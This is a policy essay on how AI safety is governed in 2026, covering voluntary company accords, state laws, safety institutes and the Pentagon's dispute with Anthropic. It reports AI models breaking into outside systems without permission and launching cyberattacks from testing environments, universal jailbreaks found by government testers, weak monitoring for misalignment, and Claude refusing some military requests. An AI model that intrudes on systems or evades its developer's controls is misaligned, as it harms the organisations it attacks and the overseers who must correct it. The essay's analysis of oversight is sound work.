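1. It monitors its models during training and use for dangers in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not break into other systems.
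2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies made the promise about hacking in response to that summer's security breaches. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic had by then reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

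The voluntary AI Responsibility Accord gives no company the right to inspect another, although Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies agreed only to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that even this may raise antitrust concerns.

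Outside auditing is the most important new promise, but the signatories did not agree who would choose the auditors or what standards they would apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that companies also don't have to publish the results. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor, or hire a strict one and keep the criticism private. The board committee may offer some protection, because if disaster follows, shareholders could sue directors who ignored a written warning.

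Five of the six companies, all but xAI, had also signed the 2023 commitments. The accord adds auditors and board oversight to those promises but no new public reporting, so researchers would have little public information for scoring it the way Wang and colleagues scored the earlier ones.

Writing for the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the accord is in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation but leaves other questions unanswered. The accord could become such a standard if the companies publish what their auditors are supposed to check.

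The government has kept some of its own rules private too. In June 2026 Trump ordered a separate voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release. The White House discussed it with the main AI companies in August (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). In September a coalition of groups asked the administration to publish the framework, arguing that Congress needed it to write good laws (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether companies are following the rules.

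### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the accord, President Macron persuaded a different group to sign the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, also signed.

Some of its promises go further than those made in Washington. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format and create a public repository for them. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers must also disclose known risks and have a way to interrupt their models. Governments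 plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

A promise to obey national standards means little in a country that has none, and the United States has no binding federal safety standards for frontier models. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. The signatories' governments also published slightly different texts. The French version in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the matters needing immediate results, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

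BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but are not on the Canadian list of signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said countries could take different approaches to overseeing models.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, doesn't object to the AI safety declaration Canada joined, but he expects it to fail unless regulators follow it up. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, he tells anyone who thinks voluntary standards work to talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge. That case may show a different weakness, because by OpenAI's account, the company followed its own rule on when to contact the police, and the rule was too weak.

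### How companies rewrite their own frameworks

Companies can change the promises in their own safety frameworks, and they have done so both to tighten their rules and to loosen them.

| Date | Company | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk under its framework | Other policies, such as its rules for users, would deal with it |
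| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones | The risks outside the company would have changed |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | It could no longer rule out that the model would help people make weapons |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added harmful manipulation and models that resist human control | More capable models might pose these risks |
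| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind | Stopping alone would not help while rivals continued |

In 2025, Anthropic took on a real burden by applying stricter safeguards to Opus 4, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. But the same month, it narrowed the model's security standard, which no longer required protection against theft of the weights by some of the company's own employees.

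In a more important revision in February 2026, Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause training. In its first framework, published in September 2023, it had promised to pause if it could not make more powerful models safe enough. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it no longer made sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the new version, Anthropic would delay development only if it led the race and thought there was a significant risk of catastrophe. In exchange, it promised regular public reports on the risks from its models, with outside review in some cases.

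Kaplan's reasoning matches the earlier testing game, in which the only developer to test does worst. Withdrawing a promise openly is also more honest than breaking it in secret. But people valued the original promise because it would apply when stopping was expensive. If a company can remove such a promise once it becomes inconvenient, the public gets little more than advance notice of a change.

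OpenAI's change has a similar cause. OpenAI promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and to announce any relaxation, but the least careful developer could still lead it to lower its standards.

These cases are too few to show that frameworks generally get weaker. Anthropic tightened its rules again in autumn 2026, when it adopted its 14-day waiting period. In the examples here, companies added tests and monitoring fairly readily but loosened the promises that could have stopped them from training or releasing a model while rivals went ahead.

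### When a state backs the promise

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, legally requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law's main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety report when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

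California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework or a materially false statement about following it. A company can write a weak framework or loosen a strong one, but it must publish any significant change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have lawfully removed a commitment to pause from its California framework, but it couldn't have lawfully ignored one that was still in the text. These rules matter less if a company puts its strongest promises outside the framework, and Anthropic has a separate voluntary policy.

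New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Before signing, Hochul negotiated softer terms than those in the version legislators passed in June 2025. That version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

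These fines are small. In the testing game, a developer gained $20 million by skipping tests, so a single $1 million fine would not deter it even if inspectors caught every breach. The European Union's maximum fine for a large developer could be several hundred times larger. The state laws probably rely more on publicity, whistleblowers, and documents that could later help people who sue than on fines.

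In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first well-known accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said this required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which it said OpenAI had not applied. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and it did not think this one could.

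The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and the Midas Project could not bring the case itself, because only the attorney general can enforce those duties. The central problem in the dispute was that a vague promise is very hard to judge, which Wang and colleagues also found with the 2023 commitments. Penalties can make this worse, because they give a company's lawyers a reason to make the next framework vaguer.

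SB 53 may also not cover some serious events. A loss of control over a model generally counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, although deception that gets around a developer's controls can count even if nobody is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI might have had no duty under California law to report it.

Existing laws provide another way to enforce a public promise. A company that makes false claims about its safety measures may be deceiving customers, which American consumer law forbids. Crowell & Moring say the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general are investigating alleged harms from AI more aggressively.

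### What an outside reviewer adds

Anthropic promised to publish risk reports, which gave outsiders something to examine. In its July 2026 report, the company judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low. METR published a review of that conclusion on 20 October.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mostly for a different reason, which was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Limited ability protects people only until the next large improvement, and someone who read only the company's conclusion could easily have missed this.

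METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. The main worry about the White House study is that companies may do better in private than their publications show, but this case shows that private evidence can also make a company look worse.

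Anthropic deserves some credit for a process that produced such blunt public criticism. METR also asked whether the evidence justified the company's conclusion about danger, which is a harder question than the White House accord requires. An auditor under the accord checks whether a company's controls work as intended, and could approve controls that pass that test but would never catch a deceptive model.

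But METR cannot make Anthropic change anything, and it depends on the company for access to confidential material. A law could reduce that dependence by guaranteeing access, or by letting officials assign the reviewer, as Newsom's expert panel suggested for licensed private verifiers.

### Whether pledges succeed by becoming law

Defenders of voluntary norms can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that the norms were meant to be temporary. The companies that signed the 2023 commitments said they intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues came into force. On this view, a pledge lets companies try out a rule before legislators know enough to write it into law, and the pledge succeeds if a law later replaces it.

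Safety frameworks are the best example of a voluntary promise becoming law. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and eight months later developers on three continents committed to frameworks in Seoul. The EU's code of practice included frameworks in 2025, and California has required them by law since January 2026. This took 28 months, whereas gene synthesis companies had screened orders for 16 years before the European Commission proposed to require it by law. Legislators could require frameworks quickly partly because the largest developers already had them and could not easily argue that they were impossible.

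At Seoul, companies promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. American legislators copied the easier half of this promise. California made companies publish their thresholds and follow what they wrote, but did not set a limit of its own. New York's legislature passed something close to a limit, but the governor negotiated its removal. The promises that companies found hardest to keep on their own are therefore still mostly voluntary in the United States.

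A pledge can also take the place of a law. Biden's commitments outlasted his executive order on AI, which had imposed some binding duties before Trump rescinded it. In 2026 Trump promoted the accord as self-regulation while resisting calls for new rules. Its signatories agreed only that, as the technology develops, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start" in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026). He may be right, because the FRONTIER Act contains many of the same ideas, including outside evaluation and internal risk management. But the accord sets no deadlines. The companies that signed it in Washington also don't face the threat of imposed rules under which companies negotiated the European code, so they can support the accord while opposing every bill that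 would make it binding.

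## Do governments know enough, and act fast enough, to lead?

If Congress turned the White House accord into law, the officials running it would need to understand the models, act before newer ones replaced them, keep a policy long enough for companies to plan around it, and judge developers without wanting something from them. Britain, China, the European Union and the United States have each managed some of this and struggled with the rest.

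### What AI safety institutes do

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and Japan set one up three months later. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) explains that all three concentrate on testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with hacking or biological weapons. The institutes also do research, help with standards and work with other countries' institutes, but they have no power to regulate.

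The British body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), has grown fastest. It has more than 100 technical staff, some of whom held senior roles at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This is good evidence that governments can recruit people who understand frontier models.

The American institute has always been small. Rob Reich, a political philosopher who worked there until January 2025, says that Congress never authorised or funded it. The Commerce Department paid for it with "couch change" (Reich 2025, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*), and Stanford University lent Reich to the government for free. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

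Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of Britain's AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts a government loan, which brings the year's total to about $15 million, and puts AISI's budget at almost six times as much. These ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one recent funding round, 6,500 times CAISI's yearly allocation of $10 million.

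### What the testers have found

Developers give the institutes access to their models voluntarily. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. All five companies had by then agreed to early testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI says developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

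Reich thinks companies gain from these arrangements. They can say they don't assess their own models, and the tests might help them in court after a disaster. He recalls that the institute had to keep explaining that it did not certify models as safe.

In its first two years, AISI tested over 30 models and shared the results mainly with companies and other parts of government, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The full *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said that for every system they examined, testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. The safeguards were improving, though. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

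AISI has also found flaws in models before their public release. Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered, and none from CAISI. The companies might have found some of these themselves, but outside testers clearly help.

The institute can study some risks without asking a company. In October 2026 AISI published a study of protein models that anyone can download. Removing dangerous material from the training data made the models safer and left their useful abilities mostly intact, but further training might undo this. That matters for the proposal to restrict access to the most dangerous biological data, because a determined user could add some of the missing knowledge to a model later. A second AISI study tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from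 limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools protects people much less.

Government testers still have large gaps in their knowledge. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely AI agents act in the real world. A test might check only whether an agent booked the right flight and miss a serious mistake it made while booking. Government laboratories can also have accidents. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that Anthropic's models have launched cyberattacks from inside AISI's testing environments.

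### What testers can't do without legal powers

An institute without legal powers can't make a developer hand over a model, fix a flaw or delay a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that voluntary review leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part or the review is too short to find the risks. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand documents and fine a company that refuses.

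Companies may be less candid with testers who can punish them, so a legislature that lets an institute block releases should also give it a right of access, instead of relying on goodwill that may disappear.

Officials also need to listen to the testers they have. By early July 2026 the US government had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and its head had reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer attributes the decision mainly to a contest for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI employs some of Washington's strongest AI specialists, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, but nobody in government is legally required to consider their findings.

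CAISI has since become less visible. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, and by November it had no permanent director. According to the Associated Press, officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House will soften the staff's findings to suit the industry. Others think the connection could bring the centre more money and influence.

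### How long rules take in Brussels and Beijing

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. China's Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and on labelling AI-generated content in September 2024.

| Rules | First proposal | Start of duties | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans on certain uses of AI | April 2021 | February 2025 | 45 |
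| EU duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 |
| EU duties for most high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | 79 |
| China's rules on generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| China's labelling rules | September 2024 | September 2025 | Just under 12 |

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, partly because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it grew more than 150-fold in the 51 months between the proposal and the date those rules began to apply.

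Passing the Act caused only part of the delay. It came into force in August 2024, but the standards bodies then missed their deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties because companies and national authorities did not have the standards and guidance they needed. Parliament and the member states agreed quickly, in less than nine months, just before the duties would have begun. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and toys, were postponed to August 2028. Critics saw the postponement as a concession to industry and to American pressure.

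China's generative AI rules are the most complete example of a state leading from the start. The Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued them about three months after the draft appeared. Companies whose public chatbots could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. By the end of 2024, officials had registered 302 generative AI services.

Companies had some influence even in this process. The draft made them responsible for the accuracy of their training data and gave them three months to retrain a model that produced banned content. The final version called for effective steps to improve data quality, removed the deadline and exempted systems they did not offer to the public.

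China's labelling rules show how a government can supply technical detail as well. Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video where people could otherwise mistake them for human work. They must also embed a hidden label in each file to identify its source, and online platforms must check for that label. Reich argues that a law requiring digital watermarks is useless unless experts in the field supply a workable standard. Chinese officials met this condition by publishing a compulsory national standard that took effect on the same day as the rules. Europe's rules for high-risk AI had no such standard when they were due to start.

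Democratic governments can also act quickly. California put its frontier AI law into force about a year after a senator introduced the bill, though the governor had vetoed a stricter one in 2024. China's two sets of rules are also narrower than the AI Act. They are regulations from government agencies, while the Act is a broad statute that needed the agreement of an elected parliament and most of 27 countries. China has no comprehensive AI law, although its cabinet planned to submit one in 2023 and again in 2024.

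The Chinese rules also deal with different dangers. They require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that threatens the state's authority. They did not require developers to test whether a model could help build a biological weapon or escape human control. Officials could move fast partly because they already knew what they wanted to censor. No government began with such a clear idea of what to require for the dangers that worry safety researchers most.

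### How American policy has changed

Since 2023, American presidents have set most federal AI policy by executive order. Companies can't plan around these orders because the next president can revoke them in a day.

| Date | What the White House did |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden ordered safety measures that included some binding duties for developers |
| January 2025 | President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office |
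| December 2025 | Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws |
| March 2026 | The administration asked Congress to override those laws and prefer light regulation |
| June 2026 | Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining models before release |
| September 2026 | Trump signed the accord with six companies and renamed AI "super intelligence" in official documents |
| October 2026 | Trump created a task force on AI policy |

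The June order changed several times before Trump signed it. In early May, the administration was considering compulsory reviews, according to Tom's Hardware. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that later that month the White House invited AI executives to the signing of a version nearly identical to the signed order, then abruptly postponed it. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft gave officials up to 90 days with a model before other trusted organisations received it, and the signed order reduced this to 30. Some people in the industry had wanted 14.

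The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces the order, including a clause that bars using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing or approval. Within weeks, the same administration had forced Anthropic to take models offline. The government can evidently act in days when alarmed, but developers had no published rule on which models it would block.

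Officials finished the testing framework in August but kept it private, so the written policy remained hard to follow (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). At the end of September, Vice President Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The White House announced the change of name that day (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). Three years after Biden's order, the federal government was reconsidering its role. Five days after the announcement, Trump asked the new task force, led by the director of national intelligence, to spend 120 days studying the risks and recommending what the government's role should be (STL.News, *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy*, 2026).

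The testing has been steadier than the politics around it. Reich said in March 2025 that most of the institute's staff had stayed after the change of president and that, as far as he knew, no company had abandoned its voluntary commitments. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the 2026 order resemble those in the order Trump revoked, although the emphasis has moved from AI safety to national security and hacking. Reich had expected this overlap because any president has reason to worry about biological weapons and cyberattacks.

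A Conservative prime minister founded Britain's institute, and the Labour government that took office in 2024 kept it and changed its name. So governments can avoid frequent reversals, which are much more likely when a policy depends on one president's orders than when several parties support it or a statute backs it.

### Governments as customers and rivals

A government that regulates AI companies may also want their products. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. He also required those systems to be reliable and controllable, so military customers share some of the aims of safety researchers, but they have less reason than the researchers to want a slower pace. "The risk of not being first is high," said Jay Clayton, who leads both the intelligence agencies and the new task force.

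Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a secret test and advice from other agencies to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to need early examination. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with nobody outside to catch its mistakes. The NSA also hacks foreign targets for intelligence, so it may want to use some of the abilities it is supposed to guard against.

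Governments also often exempt their own most dangerous uses of AI. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems that countries use only for military, defence or national security purposes. An AI developer could fairly complain that governments ask more of companies than of their own armed forces.

National security sometimes makes officials more independent of the industry. The American government cost Anthropic business when it blocked two commercial models, which an agency captured by the company would have been unlikely to do. But the White House had removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, in April after four days in the job, partly because he had worked at Anthropic. When an administration has a grudge against one developer, it's difficult to tell whether it is enforcing a safety rule or retaliating.

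### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The grudge came from a contract dispute. The US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude under a special usage policy in March 2025, according to Anthropic's court filing. That September, the department asked for permission for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

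In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline. He threatened to label the company a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply, according to TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request*. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk label. The Pentagon's deal with OpenAI became public at about the same time.

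Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| | Narrower law | Broader law |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An adversary that might sabotage or subvert government systems | Any person who might disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the technology |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin struck down the label in August 2026 | Judges upheld the label 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

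Judge Lin called the government's evidence "slim" and found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The judges in Washington had "no quarrel" with her conclusions about the narrower law. Under the broader one, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote, the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far.

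The ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not ban the company from the whole federal government. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

### Who should limit military use

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the government's argument that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026)). Officials feared that a model with built-in limits might fail during an operation. They had some reason to worry, because the court record describes Claude refusing requests that involved threat assessments and classified documents, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical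 Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

Anthropic denies that it wants to command military operations. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) accepts that operational decisions belong to the military and says the company's two exceptions concern broad areas of use. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) defends the exceptions by arguing that current models are too unreliable to run weapons without human involvement and that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. It adds that, as far as the company knew, neither exception had affected a single mission. This claim is compatible with the refusals in the court record, which seem to have concerned other tasks.

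Blanche is right that voters can't remove a chief executive who makes a bad decision about a war. A company that could change a model's behaviour during an operation would have a power nobody had given it. But Anthropic stated its two limits openly before the operation, and the department was free to buy from someone else. It did so almost at once, then punished Anthropic anyway.

The department's alternative, "all lawful uses", would rule out only what is already illegal. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The department can rewrite that directive, so it would largely be setting its own limits. Congress has a better claim to set them than either Hegseth or Amodei, because it answers to voters and doesn't have to fight wars or sell software.

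The dispute also shows that public money can weaken a safety norm. The National Institutes of Health used grants to make biologists follow safety rules, but the Pentagon used its contracts to pressure a developer to abandon two restrictions. Other developers now know what refusing can cost. Anthropic estimates its lost business at billions of dollars, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

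### Whether governments can build the capacity they lack

Some observers conclude that governments can't be trusted to lead. *Why we can't rely on governments to handle AI safety* (Capelouto, 2026), published by Semafor, quotes the China specialist Samm Sacks, who points out that weaknesses in software "don't map neatly onto state borders". A national agency may test its own country's models well and still miss an attack that uses a foreign one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, was harsher, telling The New York Times in September 2026 that "there are no adults in this room" (quoted in Parekh).

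Borders limit companies too. A developer in San Francisco has no more authority over a laboratory in Beijing than Congress does, and it may have less information, because governments have intelligence services. In November 2024, ten governments, counting the EU as one, founded an international network of safety institutes to share methods, but China was not among them. Reich describes two designs for such a network. One would include only democracies that respect human rights, while the other would admit any government willing to share scientific work on the gravest risks. The second seems better suited to the danger Sacks describes, although rival governments would probably share less about hacking than about biology.

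Supporters of government leadership answer that capacity can be built, and AISI is their best evidence, since it had no staff before 2023. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the United States could add expertise cheaply by having research centres that already work for the Pentagon, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's standards. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Officials would still make the final decision. The checks would correct technical mistakes, but the centres' main customer would be the military, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

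Ramos adds in *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong* that handing the work to the industry would not solve the problem, because companies that profit from AI should not decide how much risk society accepts. That is a good reason to repair weak public institutions instead of giving up on them. Leicht thinks governments will take control of frontier AI for security reasons whatever anyone prefers. He worries less that they will be incapable than that secretive agencies and political appointees will gain too much power. If he is right, a government with excellent testers could be more dangerous than one that knows little about AI, unless courts, legislators and the public can see what it does.

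Congress could make CAISI harder to ignore by writing its duties into law. One pending bill would do so and raise the centre's yearly funding to $20 million, the most that House rules currently allow. Bullock told Transformer that the centre could then do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". Its budget would still be about a quarter of AISI's, even though most of the leading developers are based in the United States.
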